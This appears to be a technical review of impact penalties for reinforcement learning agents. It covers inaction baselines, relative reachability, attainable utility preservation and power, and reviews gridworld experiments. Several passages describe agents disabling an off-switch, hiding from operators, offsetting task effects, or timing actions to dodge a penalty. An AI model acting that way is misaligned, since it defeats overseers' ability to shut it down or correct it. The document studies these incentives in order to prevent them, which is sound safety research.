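# Inaction baselines predicted by the agent itself: how forecasting errors distort impact and power penalties

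## Impact penalties and the inaction baseline

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to discourage the agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The right reward is difficult to write down. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room will remember to reward the delivery of the box, but may well forget the vase on the shortest path. If the reward function omits the vase, the robot loses no reward by breaking it, so it walks through the vase if that saves a second.

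Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat the impact penalty as a rough substitute for everything the designer left out. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a general penalty on large changes protects many things that nobody had time to list. It is only a rough substitute because many changes are harmless and some are the purpose of the task. The penalty also needs a baseline against which to measure change.

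### States, rewards and doing nothing

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

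The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onward under a reward function $R$. The action value $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally for $R$.

Most designs also include a no-op, written $\varnothing$, the action that stands for doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. In a gridworld, a small checkerboard environment where researchers usually test these ideas, the no-op means standing still.

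With these pieces they write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state that the actual state $s_{t+1}$ is meant to match. The deviation measure $d$ measures the difference between them, and the scale $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference weighs against the task reward. $\beta$ also separates side effects from intended effects. With a sensible $\beta$, the reward for making an omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs it requires, but the moment an agent saves by walking through a vase instead of around it does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. Most published impact penalties fit this form, though they differ in baseline, deviation measure and scale.

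### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state $s_0$, the state of the world when the agent begins to act. It works well as long as only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small environment to show what goes wrong when other things change too. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which it can do in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish.

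The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent when the human eats the sushi, because no action can then restore the state in which the sushi was on the belt. The penalty doesn't distinguish changes the agent caused from changes it only observed. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This is interference, which means acting to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that the same baseline penalizes the agent even for the movement of a clock's hands.

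The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state $s_t^{(0)}$ that the world would have reached by time $t$ if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start. A related, older baseline is the world in which the agent was never switched on. The human eats the sushi under the inaction baseline too, so the meal adds no penalty.

This repair fails in a second conveyor belt example. The belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the designer rewards the agent for lifting the vase off. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an agent that saves it is penalized at every step from then on for differing from the baseline. Suppose the penalty is one point per step and fifteen steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase in safety loses fifteen points. An agent that collects the reward, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it fall loses only the few points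 that accrue before the vase breaks. This behavior is called offsetting. The agent undoes its own effects, including those the task was meant to achieve, to bring the world back to the baseline.

Turner and colleagues responded with the stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The comparison restarts at each step from the current state. When the agent lifts the vase, it is penalized once for the difference between the vase being on the belt and off it, and the reward is enough to offset the penalty. One step later, the vase is off the belt in both the actual and baseline states, so leaving it there incurs no penalty, and putting it back would now be the deviation. The baseline is popular largely because it never penalizes the agent repeatedly for a single action and never penalizes doing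 nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it for these reasons.

Turner and colleagues also read each baseline as an assumption about where good order comes from. With the starting state, the designer assumes that things were in order when the agent arrived. With the inaction baseline, the designer trusts the processes already under way at that moment. With the stepwise baseline, the designer assumes that people and processes keep adjusting to the agent's actions, so the latest state should be respected even if the agent helped to produce it.

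That last assumption can cause problems. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) considers an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the agent gains nothing by closing it on the way out. In another version, which Lindner and colleagues credit to a later paper by Krakovna and co-authors, wind blows through the open door and knocks over a vase. Here the owner of the house would want the agent to offset the effects of opening the door. Offsetting was undesirable with the vase on the belt because the agent was undoing the task itself, whereas opening the door is only a means to the shopping.

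No formula for the baseline can distinguish these cases. Vika suggests returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to distinguish them. If the agent is rewarded in every state where the vase is safe, it loses reward by breaking the vase. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this works in general. Some tasks have no finished state that a designer could reward, and an agent that keeps collecting reward after its work is done has a reason to resist being switched off. The dispute is unresolved, and neither of the two inaction baselines is simply the correct one.

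Both also depend on the no-op being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At almost any moment, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. A baseline describes what happens by default, and Krakovna stresses in reply to a reader that it is not a judgement about what should happen. It is used to filter out events for which the agent is not responsible.

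### From distance to attainable utility

After choosing a baseline, a designer needs a deviation measure, which sets how much a given difference from the baseline matters. The better-known measures are based on what the agent could still do after acting. Counting displaced objects or atoms doesn't work, because almost any action moves a great many atoms.

Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

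$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for distance. It equals 1 if the agent is already at $y$, shrinks as the journey lengthens, and is 0 if no policy ever arrives. An obvious penalty would be the unreachability of the baseline, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. That measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free.

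Relative reachability repairs this by looking at every possible state $x$, and asking how much harder it has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(c;\, b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \max\big\{0,\; R(b;x) - R(c;x)\big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the current state, $b$ the baseline and $N$ the number of states. Pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it cuts off all the states in which the crate stands somewhere else. Pushing it along an open wall cuts off fewer states, so the penalty is smaller. Because of the maximum with zero, only losses count, and opening up new states adds no penalty.

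Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which stand for other goals that an agent might have had. The most reward an agent could obtain under one of these functions is its attainable utility for that goal. In *Conservative Agency* the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is the summed change in attainable utility relative to the no-op:

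$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The agent then maximizes its task reward minus $\lambda \cdot \text{Penalty}(s,a)/\text{Scale}(s)$, where $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$ and $\text{Scale}(s)$ is usually the sum of the no-op terms $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 10 and 6 if it does nothing for a step. Smashing a machine lowers the first to 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so the penalty is 6 and the scaled penalty is 6/16. Seizing a second machine raises the utilities to 14 and 8, which also gives a scaled penalty of 6/16. An action that reduced both utilities to zero would have a scaled penalty of exactly 1. The no-op terms appear in both the difference and the divisor.

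The absolute value is the important difference from relative reachability, because it penalizes an agent for becoming more capable as well as less. Turner and colleagues defend this seemingly perverse choice with the case of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down if it does nothing. Shutdown would leave all its attainable utilities near zero, so a penalty on losses alone would leave the agent free to hide from the operators and keep those utilities high. Penalizing changes in both directions gives hiding a large penalty.

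### Why a change in attainable utility is a change in power

*Conservative Agency* presents AUP mainly as a way to keep options open for whatever the correct goal turns out to be. Another reading, now at least as influential, is that AUP penalizes changes in the agent's power. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that first set out AUP, describes power as a position from which arbitrary goals are easier to achieve. Turning the planet into paperclips uses up resources that every other goal would need, so the attainable utilities for those goals fall. Inventing a powerful general-purpose optimization method raises nearly all attainable utilities, whereas a narrow improvement to one algorithm barely changes them.

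Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the notion exact. They take a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions and define the power of a state as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

This is the average of the optimal values after subtracting the reward for the agent's current state, multiplied by a factor that keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its current state has power 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

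The link to the AUP penalty is a piece of arithmetic. An average of absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute change in the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big| \;\ge\; \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\Big|.$$

If the auxiliary functions are a fair sample of possible goals, the right-hand side tracks how far the action shifts the agent's power from what it would have been after a no-op. So an action that shifts power a great deal cannot have a small penalty. But an action can be penalized without changing average power, if it makes one goal easier and another harder by the same amount.

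This reading has two limits. First, power in this sense depends on the distribution of goals, so if that distribution were concentrated on being shut down, the shutdown state would count as the most powerful. Second, only the agent's own power counts. Turner concedes in a comment under Vika's essay that a vase broken on the far side of the planet would never affect the agent's attainable utilities. An AUP penalty is therefore a better guard against an agent that accumulates control than against one that carelessly causes damage far away.

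### The half of the comparison that never happens

The starting state can be recorded, but the later inaction baselines are counterfactual. Once the agent lifts the vase, no sensor can observe the world in which it left the vase alone. Designers got rid of interference by switching to a baseline that has to be predicted.

According to *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), any low-impact agent needs a prediction model, a default world and a measure of impact. In the paper's notation, the inaction baseline at time $t$ is $T_\varnothing^{\,t}(s_0)$, the result of applying the no-op's transition $t$ times to the starting state. The stepwise baseline applies that transition only once, to a state the agent has just observed, although designs that try to catch delayed effects require predictions further ahead.

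Someone has to supply $T_\varnothing$, and in a gridworld the researcher can use the simulator's own rules. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a world without the agent as the threshold between beneficial and harmful outcomes, and takes the expectation over the designer's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead computes an AUP penalty from the assistant's own beliefs about a partially observed world. Its single-round version assumes that the no-op leaves the state unchanged, so the belief after doing nothing equals the belief before. This assumption is reasonable for a one-round game but not for an environment with a conveyor belt, which keeps moving when the agent does nothing.

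Most proposals leave the forecast to the agent. *Towards a New Impact Measure* computes expectations with the agent's own model. Naiff and Goel let the agent estimate the transition function and the features of the world that matter. In the basic version of AUP, the agent learns $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ along with its other values. The penalized agent therefore produces one of the two numbers used to calculate its penalty. This raises the questions of how the agent arrives at that number and how errors in it affect the penalty and the agent's behaviour.

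## How an agent predicts what would have happened without its action

An agent can predict what would have happened without its action by simulating the future with and without the action, by learning the value of doing nothing from experience, or by comparing conditional probabilities. These methods require different amounts of knowledge about the world, and they differ in what "doing nothing" means.

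An agent deciding whether to act has to predict what will happen if it acts and what will happen if it doesn't. Once it has acted, it observes the first outcome but can still only predict the second. Naiff and Goel use "causal" for reasoning about a choice not yet made and "counterfactual" for reasoning about a past event.

### Simulating both futures

The simplest simulation for the stepwise baseline applies the no-op once, to the state just before the agent's action. This misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent takes a vase from a shelf and puts it on a conveyor belt, which will drop it two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still intact, as it would have been on the shelf had the agent done nothing. The agent could still lift the vase off the belt, so hardly any goal has become harder to achieve and the penalty is close to zero. When the vase falls, it falls in the new baseline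 too, because one more no-op would not have saved it, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by using inaction rollouts. An inaction rollout is the sequence of states that follows if the agent takes only no-ops from a given state onward. One rollout starts from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and the penalty depends on how far they diverge. The vase breaks in the rollout that starts on the belt and stays whole in the one that starts on the shelf. In Naiff and Goel's notation, the two states to compare after $\tau$ steps are

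$$T_\varnothing^{\,\tau-1}\big(T(s_t,a_t)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad T_\varnothing^{\,\tau}(s_t).$$

Both futures last $\tau$ steps and only their first action differs.

A designer must also decide when to compare them. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single future step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues include every future step through what they call the rollout value:

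$$RV_x(\tilde s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(\tilde s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big).$$

Here $\tilde s_t$ is either the actual or the baseline state, and $\tilde s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state that follows it after $k$ no-ops. $V_x$ is whatever the deviation measure cares about: the reachability of one particular state, or the attainable utility for one auxiliary goal. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1, so the rollout value is an average over the simulated future in which nearby steps count most. The penalty is then

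$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t)\big),$$

where $w_x$ is a weight and $f$ either keeps only losses or takes the absolute value.

For the vase, take a single goal whose attainable utility is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The rollout from the shelf has value 1. In the rollout from the belt, the vase survives for two terms of the sum, so the value is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$. The difference is 0.81, whereas an immediate comparison gives 0. If the belt is longer and the vase breaks after twenty steps, the difference shrinks to $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. Because the averaging over time comes before $f$, an early gain for a goal can cancel a later loss for the same goal. Applying $f$ at every step and summing afterwards would prevent this.

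In a deterministic world nobody needs to store the whole rollout. If $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ when the agent does nothing, then

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(I(s)).$$

(The recursion printed in the paper has an extra factor of $1-\gamma$ on the last term, which does not agree with the sum above.) If nothing changes unless the agent acts, then $I(s) = s$ and the rollout value is $V_x(s)$. If the world has chance events, $I(s)$ is not a single state, so the agent has to average over many rollouts. This is why Krakovna and colleagues could not run their recursive version in an off-switch environment.

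The original 2018 definition of AUP has expectations built in. It also does without states, since a real agent only has a history $h$ of its past actions and observations. The agent's model $p(o_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ gives the probability of the next observation, given that history and the next action. For the first action of a plan, the penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_u 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Big|\mathbb{E}_p\big[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_p\big[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\big]\Big|.$$

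The history $h_{\text{inaction}}$ continues with no-ops until the end of the plan, and $h_{\text{action}}$ continues with $a_t$ and then no-ops. $Q_u$ is the highest utility the agent expects it could attain after a given history under the utility function $u$. The sum runs over all computable utility functions, and $\ell(u)$ is the length of a program that computes $u$, so functions with shorter programs get more weight.

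The agent makes a separate comparison for each later action in a plan. If it plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, the baseline for the walk is opening the door and then doing nothing for two steps. The agent compares this baseline with opening the door, walking, and then doing nothing for one step.

The agent uses the model $p$ in this formula to predict what it will observe after inaction and after the action, and to work out the best it could achieve from each endpoint. In an example published with the definition, a human may switch the agent off, and the agent can disable the switch. The agent has three equally weighted goals, each worth 1 if it stands in a certain square and 0 if it has shut down. If the agent gives shutdown a 95% probability, disabling the switch raises every attainable utility by 0.95, so the penalty is 0.95. If it gives shutdown a 0.1% probability,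 the penalty for the same act is 0.001. If it then sees the human get the switch ready, its forecast changes and the penalty jumps to nearly 1.

Current world models are often neural networks that generate whole trajectories. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an ordinary world model, which generates the alternative future from scratch, from a counterfactual world model, which edits the trajectory that actually occurred to fit a different action. Kim and colleagues built their counterfactual model to make ordinary reinforcement learning more efficient, but an agent computing a stepwise baseline after the fact faces the same prediction problem.

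### Learned values as forecasts

An agent can also forecast inaction without simulating anything. In the basic version of AUP it does so with a standard method called Q-learning. Whenever action $a$ takes it from $s$ to $s'$, it adjusts its estimate of the action value for each auxiliary reward function:

$$Q_{R_i}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a) + \alpha\Big[R_i(s,a) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_{R_i}(s',a') - Q_{R_i}(s,a)\Big].$$

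The term in brackets is the difference between the estimate based on the latest step and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference is added to the previous estimate.

When $a$ is the no-op, this rule updates a forecast of inaction. Suppose the agent's estimate of $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ is 10. The agent does nothing, receives no auxiliary reward, and reaches a state where its best action is worth 8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the new target is 7.92, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate falls to about 9.79. Over many visits, the estimate settles near the average value of what follows a no-op in $s$. The rule produces one number per goal and does not describe the world in which the agent did nothing.

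This method requires experience but no transition function. Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty converges under the usual assumptions for Q-learning, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. An agent that has rarely chosen inaction in some state has little basis for its forecast there.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses this approach. Its "self-imagination" is a set of action values that the agent learns for random reward functions from its own steps. The agent has to reach a goal in a gridworld full of vats, which it can smash to shorten its path. Nothing in the gridworld moves by itself, so the effect of standing still is very easy to learn.

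Because the update rule takes a maximum over next actions, $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting as well as possible for $R_i$. This value can differ greatly from the value of continuing to do nothing.

Turner and colleagues show the difference with another off-switch. The agent shuts down permanently unless it chooses the action *disable* within the first two time steps. The only auxiliary reward function, $R_{\text{on}}$, gives 1 for every step the agent is running. Their experiments use $\gamma = 0.996$, so an agent that runs forever receives $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$, while one that has shut down receives nothing more. Comparing *disable* with the shutdown that inaction actually leads to would therefore produce a penalty of about 250.

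The one-step comparison at the first time step goes like this:

- If the agent disables the switch now, it runs forever, and $Q_{R_{\text{on}}}(s_1,\text{disable}) = 250$.
- If it does nothing now, the best continuation under $R_{\text{on}}$ is to disable the switch at the second step. It again runs forever.

Turner and colleagues give the no-op a value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$, which leaves a penalty of 1. But under their stated reward function, the agent is also running during the idle step and should receive a reward of 1 for it, so the action and the no-op both have a value of 250 and the penalty is 0. In both calculations, the forecast of "inaction" includes the act that the penalty should deter.

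If the agent waits until the second step, a no-op does lead to shutdown, so $Q_{R_{\text{on}}}(s_2,\varnothing)$ is only 1 and disabling the switch has a penalty of 249. The agent can avoid nearly all of this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier. In the off-switch test, the agent that relied on learned values alone did disable the switch.

Their remedy combines learned values with simulation. The agent simulates two branches past the second step, one with *disable* followed by no-ops and one with only no-ops, then compares its learned values at the two endpoints. It is still running in the *disable* branch but has shut down in the other, so the full penalty of about 250 returns. The planning agents in their experiments simulate both branches up to the ninth time step.

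An agent may not need a simulator to compute rollout values. The recursion for these values has the same form as the Q-learning update, with a no-op in place of the best action, so the agent could in principle learn them from its own experience of taking no-ops. Krakovna and colleagues left model-free baselines to future work.

### What the simulated agent does after the first step

Every rollout needs a rollout policy, which is a rule for the simulated agent's later behaviour. More no-ops are the natural choice in the branch without the action. Lindner and colleagues question using them in the branch with the action as well, writing that an agent may then jump but may not plan its landing. The simulated agent leaves the ground and then does nothing, so the penalty for jumping includes the damage from a fall that the real agent would have avoided. The same rule will make any action look dangerous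 if it is safe only because of what the agent does next.

The rule also distorts how the agent's later actions are penalized. In the shopper example, nobody closes the front door in the inaction rollout, so as soon as the agent opens the door, it is penalized for the vase that the wind would blow over. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door.

No-ops are still a reasonable assumption because a human may switch the agent off halfway through a plan, and then it really will do nothing. If every step of a plan has a small penalty under inaction rollouts, the operators can interrupt it at any point without much harm. This is one of the advantages claimed for AUP in its original definition. However, the rollouts can also make the agent time its actions oddly. In a gridworld where the agent had to cross a dog's path, it put off crossing until near the end of its plan,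 because a simulated agent that entered the path earlier and then stopped would have been in the dog's way.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's current policy for the rollout instead. The simulated jump would then end in a landing, and the simulated shopper could close the door. However, the agent would have to predict the effects of all the actions it might take, whereas inaction rollouts require predicting only the effects of the current action and the no-op. The policy and the penalty also depend on each other, so training has to adjust both together, and early in training the simulated agent may not have learned to land. If the baseline branch keeps its no-ops, the stepwise baseline would also lose one of the properties that made it popular, because even doing nothing for a step can incur a penalty when the simulated agent resumes its plan afterwards in only one branch.

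Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and compares the result with that of $\tau$ no-ops from the same starting state. Within that window it can open a door, walk out and close it again, and it is penalized only for differences that remain at the end. Offsetting becomes possible again inside the window, and the penalty misses effects that appear after the window ends. They consider some short-term offsetting desirable. Reversing a change made long ago is riskier, since people may have made decisions that depend on it.

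The baseline branch doesn't have to use the no-op either. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as the default for a self-driving car. A designer would have to specify such a policy for each kind of task, and the agent would have to predict the effects of steering as well as those of doing nothing.

### Conditioning on the AI having stayed off

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) use a baseline in which the AI was never switched on, rather than one in which it takes no-ops. In their setup, the signal to start the AI travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and $\neg X$ is the event that the signal is blocked and the AI stays off. The penalty depends on how much the probable state of the world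 given $X$ differs from that given $\neg X$.

The noise is there for a mathematical reason. The probability of some fact $V$ given that the AI stayed off is

$$P(V\mid\neg X) = \frac{P(V \text{ and } \neg X)}{P(\neg X)},$$

which has no meaning if $P(\neg X)$ is zero. Any positive probability will do. If the gas blocks the signal one time in a million, and $V$ holds in half of those cases, then $P(V \mid \neg X)$ is 0.5. The designers can therefore be almost certain that their AI will start. A running AI knows that $X$ occurred, so it has to make the comparison with its prior probabilities, the ones that do not yet take its own activation into account.

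The facts have to be fairly coarse. A complete description of a world would settle whether the AI was running in it, so its probability would be zero given either $X$ or $\neg X$. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is the largest gap for any combination of values:

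$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w\mid X) - P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|.$$

The AI estimates both probabilities with its own probability module, so nobody has to measure these variables. In another version, the AI's impact counts as low if an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, looking at the world perhaps fifty years later, could not tell whether the AI had ever been on. The AI can't run such a reasoner, so it has to estimate what the reasoner would conclude.

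Conditional probabilities can differ from counterfactuals. Suppose AIs usually stayed off because their developers had gone bankrupt. Then $P(\cdot\mid\neg X)$ would describe a world with bankrupt developers, and the comparison would attribute the developers' solvency to the AI. Using random noise in the wire to block the signal largely avoids this, because a blocked signal is then evidence of very little else. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a counterfactual comparison might be preferable if one cares only about what the AI causes, but they use conditional probability for simplicity.

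Even with the wire, the world given $\neg X$ is slightly strange, because its engineers were almost certain that the AI would start and it didn't. They would probably question their probability estimates and try again, so this baseline may well contain an AI that starts a little late. Armstrong and Levinstein point to techniques that might make the AI disregard these reactions, but do not develop them in the paper.

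An AI that stayed off also differs from one that is on and taking no-ops. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. People may walk around a motionless robot or stop to look at it. Comparing $X$ with $\neg X$ counts these effects as impact, but a no-op baseline does not, because the robot is there in both branches. To remove such effects, Armstrong and Levinstein would seal the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active and any visible difference comes from its decisions.

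Lindner and colleagues propose a similar comparison for agents that act step by step. They would compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline's actions, which averages over disturbances the agent did not cause. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that made this comparison.

### How much the agent has to know

| How the agent gets its baseline | What it needs |
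|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | The effect of one no-op in the state before the action |
| Stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts | The effect of the current action, then of repeated no-ops |
| Inaction baseline | The starting state, the number of steps since then, and the effect of that many no-ops |
| Rollouts under the agent's own policy | The effects of every action the policy might take |
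| Learned $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ | Enough experience of standing still in $s$, and good value estimates for the states that follow |
| Probabilities given $\neg X$ | Prior probabilities for its own activation and for everything on the list of variables |

To produce a baseline state, an agent needs only a partial model, one that predicts what happens in each state if the agent takes no action (a no-op). This can still be demanding, since a robot in an office would have to predict what everyone else there does next.

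The inaction baseline formally needs the same partial model as the stepwise one, but after a thousand steps the agent has to apply that model a thousand times in succession, starting from the initial state. It can't replace the simulated state with a directly observed one along the way. A designer could instead calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with an inaction rollout, but the agent would then need a complete model that also covers the effects of its other actions.

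An agent with a partial model also can't calculate the baseline's attainable utility by planning, because that requires a model of all the actions, even if the agent reached the baseline state by no-ops alone. Turner and colleagues' planning agents use learned values instead.

For agents outside a gridworld, Naiff and Goel propose an imperfect model that uses past observations and a proposed action to estimate probabilities for the next observation. The agent would have to use this one model to infer both the baseline and its own deviation from that baseline.

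## What the experiments tested, and whose model they used

Early gridworld experiments on impact penalties took the outcome of inaction from the simulator that ran the game, so the agent's forecast of what would follow a no-op could not be wrong. Later experiments replaced the simulator with learned values or the judgement of language models. None of the experiments below made a working penalty's forecast of inaction worse by a known amount and measured how the agent's behaviour changed. The evidence is therefore weak on what happens when the forecast is wrong, though it is strong on which baselines and deviation measures create bad incentives.

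The usual definitions of inaction baselines encourage researchers to compute them from the environment's true dynamics. Lindner and colleagues define both baselines in terms of $T$, the true transition distribution, which a researcher can look up in a gridworld.

### Gridworlds with an exact forecast

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared 24 penalties, combining each of three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with eight deviation measures. The measures used unreachability, relative reachability or attainable utility, mostly with and without discounting for distance. Some counted only losses, while others counted changes in both directions.

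For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in each gridworld for 10,000 episodes. The agent explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes and not at all after that. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds. The agent was scored with a performance function that it never observed, scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour that the gridworld tests for. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. These results therefore show each penalty at its best, since a designer in the real world has no hidden score to tune against.

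A perfect environment model supplied the state that would follow a no-op, but the agent had to estimate reachability and attainable utility from the transitions it had experienced. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other. It could therefore know exactly where the vase would be if it did nothing and still misjudge what it could achieve from there.

In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it left the dish alone most of the time. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline because the agent took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, every penalty scored close to 1. With the starting-state baseline, unreachability still avoided interference, but only because nothing the agent does can bring the starting state back, so the penalty stays at its maximum and doesn't influence the agent's choices.

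The vase world tests for offsetting, and all the penalties with the stepwise baseline did well in it. With the inaction baseline, most of the discounted penalties led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. Undiscounted penalties that counted only losses did not cause this behavior. Lifting a vase is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset.

In the vase world, penalising only losses in discounted attainable utility should have led to offsetting under the inaction baseline, but the agent sometimes left the vase where it was safe. Krakovna and colleagues think the learned values had probably not converged. If they are right, an estimation error accidentally improved the agent's behaviour, which is a reason not to treat good behaviour as evidence of a good forecast.

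The third gridworld contains a box that the agent can push either into a corner or to a place from which it can be retrieved. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline because either push is irreversible in the strict sense and so incurs the maximum penalty. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so even an agent without a simulator could easily have predicted what would happen if it did nothing.

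Krakovna and colleagues also ran an off-switch test, using only the starting-state and inaction baselines. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted both gains and losses.

### Nine steps of perfect foresight

The following year, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each designed around one possible mistake:

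- In *Options*, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner.
- In *Damage*, a human paces across the route and the agent can bump into them.
- In *Correction*, the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off-switch within two steps.
- In *Offset*, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and may then put it back.
- In *Interference*, a pallet is moving towards a human and the agent can block it.

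The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 hidden points for the side effect. In Correction, it could not reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best it could do was leave the task undone.

Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for each trial, each giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. A model-free agent learned the attainable utilities over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. The other AUP agents were planners that used perfect models for their nine-step rollouts. They could therefore predict exactly which state inaction would lead to, but had to estimate what they could achieve from that state.

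The full version of AUP, with the stepwise baseline and an absolute-value penalty, got the best outcome in all five gridworlds. Turner and colleagues also ran ablations, changing one design choice at a time, and these failed where one would expect. With the starting-state baseline, the agent disabled the off-switch and blocked the pallet. With the inaction baseline, it failed only Offset. When the penalty counted only losses, it failed only Correction. Relative reachability, which combined an inaction baseline with a penalty on losses, failed both Correction and Offset. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass everything with the stepwise baseline and an absolute-value penalty, but did not test this.

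An ordinary Q-learning agent with no penalty failed the Options, Damage and Correction gridworlds. It passed Offset and Interference, which is unsurprising because those two test for bad incentives that a poorly designed penalty creates.

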